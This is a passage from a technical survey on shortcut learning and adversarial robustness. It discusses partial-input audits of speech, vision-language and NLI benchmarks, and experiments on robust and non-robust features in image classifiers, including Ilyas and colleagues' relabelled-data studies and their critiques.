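This is remove-and-retrain, and the loss is large. In a separate run, an LSTM trained on complete recordings rose from 7.35% to 35.32% when the researchers trimmed only the test recordings. Retraining therefore recovers about 8 of those 28 points. Unlike the low-pass filter on CIFAR-10, trimming removes a lot of information that retraining can't replace.

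Müller and colleagues suspect that much of the published progress on this dataset came from detectors using silence. The trimming experiment can't show that they used its duration, because trimming also removes the sound of the silence. Recorded silence contains faint room and microphone noise that a synthesiser may fail to imitate, and a detector could legitimately use this. The network trained only on the duration of the silence gives clearer evidence about duration, but it is a different network from any in the trimming experiment.

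Silence also isn't the only cue. On the development set, which researchers use while building a detector, the trimmed CNN had an error rate of only 0.68%. Duration alone gave an error rate of 31.09% there, about twice its error on the test set, which includes more kinds of fake whose silences are clearly too short. The detectors had apparently learned other features that worked well on the development recordings but not on the fakes in the test set.

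### Visual benchmarks without the pictures

Researchers now run the same audit on benchmarks for multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures and videos. The usual check is a blind test, where a model answers the questions without seeing the pictures or videos. This test shows what a model can already guess, but not what it could learn to guess from patterns in the benchmark.

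Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers look for those patterns before releasing a benchmark. They divide the test questions at random into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that hadn't trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the right option. For a numerical one, it depends on how close the answer is. They used Qwen2-7B, a small language model from 2024, and subtracted its score before training:

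| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (distances, sizes and counts in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (depth and other properties of pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen because they need the picture) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (questions that need expert knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

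The largest gains are on the two benchmarks whose designers generated questions from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions where they are an option, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of its 42.

Subtracting the earlier score matters because a model can also guess from general knowledge. GPT-4o, another 2024 model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU without the pictures, although Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from training on the other questions. Models may therefore be able to answer part of MMMU without the pictures even if its answers follow no simple pattern. A benchmark can also have a low blind score and still contain patterns that a model can learn. MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench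 had similar scores on a blind test, 24.2 and 25.5, but training added 5.4 points to the first and 13.6 to the second.

These scores don't estimate how an ordinary model would perform, because an ordinary model isn't trained on the answers to other test questions. But developers often train models on similar questions from the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 such questions. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the improvement may not have come from learning to interpret video.

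They then removed 54% of the VSI-Bench questions, using hand-written rules to pick those with the most predictable answers. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. Deleting guessable questions should lower the blind score, so the better evidence is the difference between the two scores. It grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas deleting as many questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. The researchers did not repeat the audit on the shortened benchmark, which may have new patterns.

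The results also depend on the audit's scoring rule and data split. On MMMU, the gain is −0.7 when scored by the probability of the right option but 5.4 when scored by ordinary accuracy. Questions about the same room can end up in both the training and test sets, but keeping each room's questions in a single set lowered the VSI-Bench gain only to 17.0.

In 2026, researchers applied the audit to benchmarks in which a model reads the record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a multi-step task and has to find the step where the attempt went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests rules that use only a step's position, on 14 sets of records from five benchmarks. In τ-bench, replaying the attempts could confirm a decisive wrong step in only 11.1% of the failures. In the rest, the step is labelled by convention and is nearly always the point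 where the agent gave up, so a rule that picks the last step is almost always right. On the failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position do hardly better than chance. To find out whether a model also follows such a cue, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) moves the cue within a record and leaves the error where it was.

### Why a chance-level score clears nothing

Designers also use partial-input baselines to certify that datasets have no shortcuts. But a dataset can have shortcuts even if a network trained on part of the input scores no better than chance, because two parts of an input can work like the two coin flips described earlier, which predict the label only in combination.

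This pattern is called an exclusive-or. Suppose that every premise ends with a meaningless digit, 0 or 1, and so does every hypothesis. The label is "yes" if the digits differ and "no" if they match, and all four combinations are equally common:

| Digit in premise | Digit in hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

If P and H are the two digits and Y is the label, then the mutual information I(P; Y) and I(H; Y) are both 0, but I(P, H; Y) is 1 bit, which is enough to determine the label. Premise-only and hypothesis-only audits would both find nothing, but a network given both sentences could get every example right by comparing the digits, without understanding either sentence.

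Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI like this, with three labels. They added one of three code words to each premise and one of three others to each hypothesis. If the words on each side have the numbers 0, 1 and 2, their scheme amounts to

label = (hypothesis number − premise number) mod 3,

where 0 means entailment, 1 neutral and 2 contradiction. Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so alone it is worthless.

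Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. When they gave BERT the last noun of the premise along with the hypothesis, accuracy rose to 74.6%, from 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. The gain of 4.5 points is equal to 15% of the 29.9% of examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues had called such examples Hard because a hypothesis-only model couldn't solve them, but Feng and colleagues used their own BERT model to identify them.

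In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The hypothesis-only model chose entailment, while the model with the added word correctly chose contradiction. People in SNLI's photographs tend to smile at cameras, and the training set contained several similar contradictions about crying children.

Some of the 15% gain probably comes from legitimate information about the premise rather than from shortcuts. In another example, the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, and the added word is "train". A toy train is a toy, so the word is relevant to the answer, although one noun is not enough to justify the label.

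Gururangan and colleagues' figures contain another clue that a hypothesis-only audit can't find. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that also occur in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. If the three labels are equally common, a classifier that answers "entailment" whenever this happens will be right in about 96% of those cases, even though it compares the two sentences only as lists of words.

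These blind spots matter when designers use the baseline to filter a dataset. SWAG's designers chose the wrong answers in this multiple-choice dataset to defeat a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model given the full input, soon solved it easily. Filtering can also create clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" leaves a dataset where "no" rules out contradiction.

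Even a low score on partial input should be compared with the score on the full input. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduces a dataset that people wrote in three rounds to fool existing models, and reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on it. In the second round, the language model RoBERTa scored 42.6% from the hypothesis alone, about 9 points above chance if the labels are equally common, and 43.3% from both sentences. The researchers rule out poor training data, since the same training took RoBERTa to about 86% on MultiNLI, and conclude that the test examples are extremely hard. But the hypothesis alone was enough for nearly all of RoBERTa's small margin over chance.

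## Training only on the features a robust model uses

In the audits of medical images and sentence pairs, researchers hid a part of the input that is easy to locate, such as the lungs or the premise. Robust features have no fixed place in an image, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to pick them out. They wanted to know whether ordinary training would produce a robust network if only robust features predicted the label.

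### What makes a feature robust

Their definitions build on the earlier one, with labels y = ±1 and rescaled features f. E is the average over the data.

- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ is above zero. On average, f(x) has the same sign as the label.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where γ is above zero and the minimum runs over all allowed perturbations δ of x. The feature still points to the correct label on average, even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input.
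- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

Suppose a linear feature f measures where an image lies along one direction, and the images have standard deviation σ along that direction. Scaling f to variance one means dividing by σ, so a perturbation of length ε can shift f by up to ε/σ. The worst perturbation then lowers the feature's usefulness from ρ to ρ − ε/σ, and the feature is robust only if ρσ > ε. This is why the faint components that Prach and Lampert isolated gave so little robust accuracy. Whether a feature is robust also depends on ε. If ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, the feature is robust for ε = 0.25 and non-robust for ε = 0.5.

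Ordinary training makes use of any useful feature, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training changes in a simple case, where each label's data form a Gaussian cloud. An ordinary classifier divides its weight on each direction by the variance s in that direction. For weak attacks, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, adversarial training replaces s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

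where λ depends on the strength of the attack. With 1/λ = 1, for example, a direction with variance 100 keeps 98% of its weight, and one with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%. So adversarial training makes the classifier much less sensitive to faint directions, but it still uses them a little.

The definitions also allow a feature to count as useful and non-robust when everything useful in it is robust. This can happen when a useless, easily disturbed quantity is added to a robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that their experiments with relabelled adversarial images rule out such combinations as the explanation for their results.

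### Matching a robust network's representation

For CIFAR-10, they built the robust dataset as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially against perturbations of length up to 0.5. As before, h(x) stands for the numbers in its last layer.
2. Take a training image x, such as a frog.
3. Pick another training image x₀ at random, whatever its label. Suppose it is a truck.
4. Change the truck image in 1,000 small steps to make ‖h(x_r) − h(x)‖ as small as possible, where x_r is the changed image. Keep every pixel within the valid range.
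5. Save x_r with the label "frog".
6. Repeat this for every training image, train a new network on the results in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

Ideally, every feature the robust network uses would be as useful in the new dataset as in the old one, and every other feature would have an average correlation of zero with the label.

The search starts from an unrelated image to meet the second condition. If it started from the frog, the distance would already be zero and the image would keep all its non-robust features. Starting from another frog would keep any non-robust features that frogs share. When the starting image is chosen at random, such as a truck, whatever remains of it is equally likely to appear under any label, so it doesn't help to predict "frog". Luo and colleagues' borrowed frequency bands work for the same reason.

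This reasoning assumes that the search changes only the features in h. Ilyas and colleagues state the assumption, but the procedure doesn't enforce it. If moving h towards "frog" also adds faint details typical of frogs, those details will leak into the new dataset and predict the label there.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in the first step and called the result the non-robust dataset. Its images mostly look like their starting images, presumably because small changes can alter an ordinary network's representation. If networks trained on this dataset were also robust, the robustness would come from the procedure and not from the choice of features. The researchers also trained other network designs on both datasets and got the same results, so the images don't merely encode the weights of one network.

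The 2019 results on the original CIFAR-10 test set were:

| Training | No attack | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing the data alone raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, and the control shows that the gain came from the choice of source network. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends partly on the data. But the network trained on the robust dataset is far less robust than the adversarially trained network used to build that dataset.

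Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and found an even larger gap:

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 3/255 | Attack of size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

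The two tables use different measures of attack size. Ilyas and colleagues limited the ℓ2 norm, which is the perturbation's length (the square root of the sum of its squared changes). Crawford and colleagues limited the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 3/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.65, and changing them all by 8/255 gives one of length 1.74. Both are longer than any perturbation allowed in the 2019 experiment, so the fall to 2.0% doesn't contradict the earlier 21.85%.

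The gap appears on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, as well as on CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues' SVHN network trained on a robust dataset had 12.7% accuracy under an attack of size 8/255, while the adversarially trained network had 63.2%.

### Why most of the robustness disappears

To find where some of the robustness was lost, Ilyas and colleagues used perturbations of length 0.25 to attack a network trained on the robust dataset. Under attack, its accuracy was 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on new images made by the same procedure and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Accuracy therefore fell about 15 points on images the network hadn't seen and another 14 when the images were no longer altered. These results don't show which features the network learned.

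In 2023, Li and colleagues questioned whether the procedure extracts robust features. They suspected that the usual attack, which repeatedly follows the network's gradient, had made the networks look more robust than they were. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) had already reported that training data alone can produce misleading gradients, so that an attack fails even though a damaging perturbation exists. Li and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

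AutoAttack, the stronger attack, lowered the accuracy of networks trained with labels only slightly more than the usual attack did. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255, accuracy was 14.35% with the usual attack and 12.37% with AutoAttack. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, it was 18.93% with AutoAttack, compared with the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2019. Weak attacks therefore explain only a little of the robustness they measured.

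Data augmentation, which makes random changes to images during training, mattered more. Compared with no augmentation, random cropping raised the accuracy of a network trained on the robust dataset from 8.24% to 18.83% under attacks of length 0.5, but only from 77.82% to 80.27% without an attack. The stored images were the same in both cases, so robustness must also depend on how the network learns from them.

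Li and colleagues conclude that data are not the only source of vulnerability, and these results support that conclusion. They also write that nobody has shown that real datasets contain features that stay robust under every learning method. But CIFAR-10 does contain robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them, because the output of a robust classifier is a function of the image and so counts as a feature. Prach and Lampert's network had a certified accuracy of 62% under small perturbations, a figure that no stronger attack could lower. It is unclear whether a researcher can put such features into a dataset without also including others.

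Crawford and colleagues tested a different explanation. They distinguished attacks that change features of the data from adversarial bugs, which exploit irregularities in one network. If training on a robust dataset gave no protection against bugs, a network could be vulnerable even though it had learned only robust features.

To tell the two apart, they trained four more networks in the same way from different random seeds. They then measured how much each successful attack on the first network changed the average prediction of the other four:

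score = (distance between the predictions for the original and the attacked image) / (typical distance between the predictions for two clean images with those two labels).

A score near 0 suggests a bug, because the attack hardly affects the other networks. A score near 1 suggests the attack changed something all the networks use. For the network trained on the robust dataset, 40.3% of successful attacks of size 3/255 scored below 0.10. At 8/255, where its accuracy fell to 2.0%, only 9.6% did, compared with 36.6% for the adversarially trained network. Bugs therefore can't explain most of the gap at that size, and Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features have re-emerged.

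The score can't show where those features came from. All five networks trained on the same altered images, so they could share a weakness that the search introduced. Crawford and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by building a second-order robust dataset, matching representations as before but using the network trained on the first robust dataset. If that network had learned only robust features, the new images should have looked like their target images, as they do in the first robust dataset. Instead they looked more like their unrelated starting images, as in the non-robust dataset, so a small change had been enough to alter the network's representation.

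This supports their explanation, but the comparison relies on looking at sample images. Training another network on the second-order dataset and attacking it would give a number to compare with the first network's 42.2%.

### Robust features made of non-robust parts

Non-robust features could re-emerge if robust ones contain them, as Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had already proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. For example, a network might recognise a dog partly from the fine texture of its nose. That texture is easy to disturb, but it is part of a larger pattern, the whole dog, that is hard to disturb. Springer and colleagues call such features entangled, unlike accidental patterns in the dataset that are unrelated to the dog's visible form.

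To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, they trained a classifier on adversarial images with random new labels, so that, as far as possible, only non-robust features were useful. They then tested it on robustified CIFAR-10 images, made by the matching procedure described above. If the two kinds of features were unrelated, the classifier should have scored 10%, which is chance. It scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on test sets made from four networks with different degrees of robustness.

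Because a few robust features may have helped to predict the random labels, Springer and colleagues also trained a classifier on adversarial images with systematically wrong labels, so that relying on robust features would lead to wrong answers. Without entanglement, the classifier should have scored below chance, but it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11.1%, a classifier trained the same way scored between 21.8% and 24.4%.

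The scores on CIFAR-10 are barely above chance, so the ImageNet result is the better evidence. Both tests depend on the robustified images containing only robust features. If the search had also added separate non-robust features to the test images, the classifiers could have beaten chance without any entanglement. Crawford and colleagues' results make that harder to rule out, since networks trained on such images seem to learn non-robust features.

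If robust and non-robust features are entangled, a dataset can't be cleanly restricted to the robust ones. An image that shows the whole dog also shows the nose, and nothing in ordinary training favors one over the other. Crawford and colleagues argue that the features a network learns depend on how it processes the images as well as on the dataset. Part of the 2019 network's 85.40% accuracy may therefore come from non-robust features that leaked into the dataset, so not all of it can count as evidence that robust features are sufficient.

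In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) separated robust and non-robust features by design. Small networks had to reconstruct 100 numbers after compressing them through a layer of 20 units. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the numbers by 6.0 to represent robust features, and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. In all four settings, the adversarially trained network stopped representing the 70 scaled-down numbers, and only those. The ordinary network kept all 100 numbers in two of the settings.

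Such a clean split is unlikely in photographs. Each faint number could add at most 0.04 to the squared error and each strong one up to 36, so ignoring the faint ones added little to the network's error. The networks also had no labels to predict. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove non-robust features completely when they are unconnected to robust ones.

A dataset can also make networks robust without consisting of robust features, so robustness after ordinary training doesn't prove that a dataset contains only such features. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) reports that ordinary training on a small synthetic version of CIFAR-10, with 50 images per class, produces robust networks. But a network trained on the original CIFAR-10 couldn't clearly separate the classes in these images, which the paper compares to adversarial examples.

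### Are non-robust features useful outside supervised learning?

Li and colleagues also questioned whether non-robust features are real features. They point out that a meaningless pattern planted in images can predict a label perfectly, so usefulness for supervised classification is a low bar. They propose that a truly useful feature should work under several learning methods, and tested four:

- Supervised learning, which predicts the labels.
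- Contrastive learning, which makes a network give similar representations to differently altered copies of one image.
- Masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion, which removes added noise.

The last three methods don't use labels. For each method, Li and colleagues trained a network on the restricted images, then used labels to train a linear classifier on the network's representations. They tested the classifier on ordinary images and computed the relative accuracy described earlier, without correcting for chance. The worst-case relative usefulness is the lowest of the four ratios.

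On CIFAR-10, the worst case was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, Li and colleagues report 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones. However, their table shows a lower figure for non-robust features under contrastive learning, 0.074.

The robust dataset was easier to learn from without labels than the non-robust one. Li and colleagues let the search change the starting image as much as necessary for the robust dataset, but limited the change to a length of 0.5 for the non-robust one. Each non-robust image is therefore almost entirely an unrelated photograph. Without labels to single out the faint part that matches the label, a model will mostly learn to represent the photograph. The low score may partly measure how faint the features are.

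Another of their experiments suggests that faintness isn't the whole explanation. They extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels, this time starting from random noise, so that no other photograph competed with the features. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of each learning method on these images:

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked image | Diffusion |
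|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked-image network | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion network | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Contrastive learning reached 60.02% with features from a contrastive network, while supervised learning, which had the labels throughout, reached 18.71%. When the search started from photographs, contrastive learning reached 41.80% and supervised learning 22.18%. So some non-robust features seem to suit one method much better than another. The evidence from the masked-image network is weaker, because contrastive learning did almost as well with that network's features as masked image modelling did.

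Adversarial examples made for one supervised network also usually fooled supervised networks of other designs, but they transferred poorly to networks trained by other methods, even when the design was the same. How well they transferred between training methods depended on the attack, however. An attack based on the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a simpler attack, which pushed the representation of the attacked image away from that of the original, lowered it to 33.20%.

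Usefulness across methods is a reasonable test of how general a feature is, but a poor test of whether it is real. A hairline fracture may occupy only a few pixels of an X-ray and still be the right reason for the diagnosis, yet a network trained to fill in missing parts of X-rays might never represent it. Conversely, all four methods would probably learn to represent the water behind a ship, which is a shortcut for recognising ships. The worst-case score also depends on which methods the researcher includes, since adding a method can lower the score but never raise it.

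Springer and colleagues instead ask whether separately trained networks learn the same features, a standard they call universality. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on images that contained, as far as possible, only the features of another network. It scored 58.3% when the other network was also ordinary, and 79.9% when the other network had been adversarially trained against very small perturbations. By this standard, the features of slightly robust networks are more widely shared, but those of ordinary networks are far from arbitrary.

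An explanation of an ordinary classifier should not exclude a feature for failing either standard. The classifier learned from labels, so it may rely on a feature that only supervised learning can use.

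## Training on adversarial perturbations with changed labels

The best evidence that non-robust features are enough for supervised learning comes from training a network on mislabelled photographs. In the same 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training photograph very slightly, until a trained network misclassified it, and then relabelled it as the class the network had predicted. A new network trained only on these photographs still classified many ordinary photographs correctly.

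For CIFAR-10, the steps were:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. Take a training image x, such as a dog, and choose a target label t, such as "cat".
3. Among all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 0.5, search in 100 small steps for the one that minimises L(x′, t), the error the network would make if t were the right answer.
4. Save that image with the label "cat".
5. Repeat this for every training image, train a new network on the results alone, and test it on the original test images with their true labels.

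Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers, changes each by about 0.009, or roughly 2 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. A person looking at the result still sees a dog and assumes the label "cat" is a mistake.

A perturbation this small can't reverse a robust feature, so the image still has the robust features of a dog. Only something faint that the first network responds to connects the image with "cat". A new network that learns this faint property should recognise ordinary cats if they have it too, and do badly on them if it is only a quirk of the first network.

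### Random and fixed targets

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target labels in two ways. In the random version, each image gets one of the ten labels with equal probability, including its own. About a tenth of the images therefore keep the right label, but an image's original class doesn't help predict its new label. In the fixed version, each image gets the label of the next class on the list, t = (y + 1) mod 10, so every bird is labeled "cat" and every deer is labeled "dog".

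With fixed targets, there are two rules that fit the training data. The new network can learn that things that look like birds are called "cat", which will give the wrong answer on nearly every ordinary photograph. Or it can learn the faint cat features that the attack added, which will give the right answer on ordinary cats. Ideally, features would relate to the new labels like this, where a positive correlation means that the feature points to the same label as it does on ordinary images:

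| Kind of feature | Correlation with random targets | Correlation with fixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and non-robust | Positive | Positive |
| Robust | About zero | Negative |

The version with fixed targets is the stricter control. If the attack also shifts some robust features towards the target, a network trained on random targets can gain accuracy by using them, whereas a network trained on fixed targets loses accuracy by using robust features because they still mostly indicate the original class.

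The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and the share of above-chance accuracy recovered. It includes a 2026 replication by Crawford and colleagues. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes. The perturbations for this dataset had a maximum length of 3.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, 2019 | Restricted ImageNet, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
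| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| Share recovered, random targets | 62% | 90% | 62% |
| Share recovered, fixed targets | 40% | 62% | 28% |

The shares are calculated using a chance accuracy of one divided by the number of classes. That is right for CIFAR-10 but debatable for Restricted ImageNet, where 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes included are dogs. If each of those 203 classes supplies the same number of test pictures, always answering "dog" scores 58%. With 58% as chance accuracy, the shares are 77% for random targets and only 16% for fixed ones.

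The lower baseline is probably fairer, because a network can't learn from either relabelled dataset that dogs are common. Random targets are spread evenly over the nine labels. With fixed targets, if the labels follow the order in which the paper lists them, the dogs all become "cat", and a network that always guessed the most common training label would score about 2%. However, a network that tends to answer "dog" could still score well just because dogs are common. Accuracy for each class would show whether this happened, and until it is available, the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to trust.

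On CIFAR-10, the random-target result replicated almost exactly and the fixed-target result fell by 10 points, but both are well above chance. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that other researchers collected later, and got 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones. Years of tuning networks to the standard test set therefore can't explain the result.

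These accuracies are lower bounds on the accuracy a classifier can reach using non-robust features. The perturbations contain only features that one network had learned and that an attack of limited size could add. The researchers also had no good way to decide when to stop training, because the validation images had changed labels too.

### What the network learned from fixed targets

Ilyas and colleagues compared the network's predictions with both the true labels and the shifted ones to find out which of the two rules it had learned from fixed targets. On ordinary test images, 43.7% of its predictions matched the true label and 16.2% matched the shifted label. The remaining 40% matched neither.

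They then repeated the whole procedure with an adversarially trained network in the first step. A perturbation of this size seldom changes such a network's prediction, so it should add few features of the target class:

| Network used to make the perturbations | Random targets, true labels | Fixed targets, true labels | Fixed targets, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
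| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The lower row is a control. The procedure and the wrong labels were the same, but the new network mostly learned the shifted labels. So the 43.7% depends on what an ordinary network's perturbations contain.

That figure also rules out the mixtures mentioned earlier, which combine a robust feature with a useless quantity. An attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on fixed targets would learn the shifted labels.

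Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that ordinary networks use non-robust features even when predictive robust ones are available. The fixed-target data support this only in part. Each perturbation was optimized to make a network predict the target class as strongly as possible, so the non-robust features in these images may be much stronger than in ordinary photographs. A network that relies on them more than on robust features here might give them less weight in ordinary training.

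### How much of the result comes from robust features?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters each wrote new code and replicated the relabelled-data experiments. Their objections concern how to interpret the results.

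In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether faint robust features in the perturbations could account for some of the accuracy. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10, which gave him ten features, one for each class. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, f(x) = w·x, so he could prove how much a perturbation of length 0.25 can change it, rather than rely on an attack to estimate this. He then reduced every relabelled image to its values for these ten features, trained a linear classifier on them, and tested it on the ordinary test set.

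With random targets, the classifier scored 23.5%, so robust features alone can raise accuracy well above chance. With fixed targets it scored 6.81%, which is below chance, as expected if the robust features were still associated with the original classes. Goh concludes that the random-target result should be interpreted cautiously, but that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target result.

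He describes the first figure as 23.5% "out of 88%", but in the paper the CIFAR-10 network trained on random targets scored 63.3%. He may have read the next column of the same table, which gives 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet, or he may have used 87.68%, the CIFAR-10 accuracy with the non-robust dataset from the representation-matching experiment. His other comparison, 6.81% "out of 44%", matches the CIFAR-10 column.

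The correction strengthens his objection. Robust features scored 13.5 points above chance, which is 17% of the gain if the full score is 88% but 25% if it is 63.3%. Training on the adversarially trained network's perturbations, which should contain few non-robust features, gave a similar score of 25.2%.

Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, because a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can. The figure is a lower bound on how much robust features could contribute. It doesn't show that the network that scored 63.3% got a quarter of its gain from them, since that network may have used non-robust features to classify the same images.

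Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who also wrote the original paper, accept this point in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) and write that it was one of their main reasons for making the version with fixed targets. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random targets, the feature's average product with the assigned label starts at 0, and the attack can raise it to 0.1, which is enough to learn from. With fixed targets, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", so the product starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9.

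This reply seems right, and it means that anyone who cites the experiment as evidence about non-robust features should cite the lower, fixed-target figure.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, asked whether every perturbation that fools a network contains features that another network can learn. He suspected that the usual attack adds such features because each step moves the image in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in the target class. If the target is "airplane", that direction may make a picture of a dog slightly bluer, since airplanes usually appear against the sky.

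To prevent this, he trained ten more ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. He then searched for a perturbation that minimised

L(f, x, t) + average over the ten networks of L(f_i, x, y).

The first term is small when the attacked network f classifies the perturbed input as the target t, and the second is small when the other ten networks still classify it as the original class y. A perturbation that makes both terms small exploits something specific to f.

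He made relabelled datasets with fixed targets using both the standard attack and his own. Some of the perturbations had a maximum change of 8/255 to any number (ℓ∞), and the others had a maximum length of 2.5 (ℓ2), five times the length that Ilyas and colleagues allowed. The last two columns give the accuracy of a new network trained on each dataset:

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
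|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferable, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferable, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fooled the attacked network almost as often as the standard ones, but they hardly ever fooled a new network, even though it was not among the ten. Networks trained on the perturbed images learned the shifted labels and almost nothing about the true ones. An attack can therefore succeed without changing any feature useful on real images, so a successful attack is not evidence that a non-robust feature exists. The retraining experiment is needed to show that one exists.

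He also built a problem in which the only features to learn are robust. The images are all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule classifies the images perfectly and withstands huge perturbations. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, perturbations of 0.01 per pixel changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. Apparently the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

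Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis requires only that some do, since fixing every quirk of a network would still leave those. They also count the experiment as support for their account of transfer, the tendency of attacks designed for one network to fool others. In the original paper, Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network designs on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they do not transfer and networks do not learn from them.

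Another part of the reply is less convincing. Engstrom and colleagues point out that their fixed-target network agreed more with the true labels than with the shifted ones, and argue that the reverse would have happened if the attack had merely leaked a few non-robust features. But in the replication with the standard ℓ∞ attack, the network agreed more with the shifted labels (40.4%) than with the true ones (23.7%). So the rule a network learns from fixed targets depends on the attack or the training settings. The 23.7% still shows that the perturbations contained useful features, but it doesn't follow that networks generally prefer non-robust features to robust ones.

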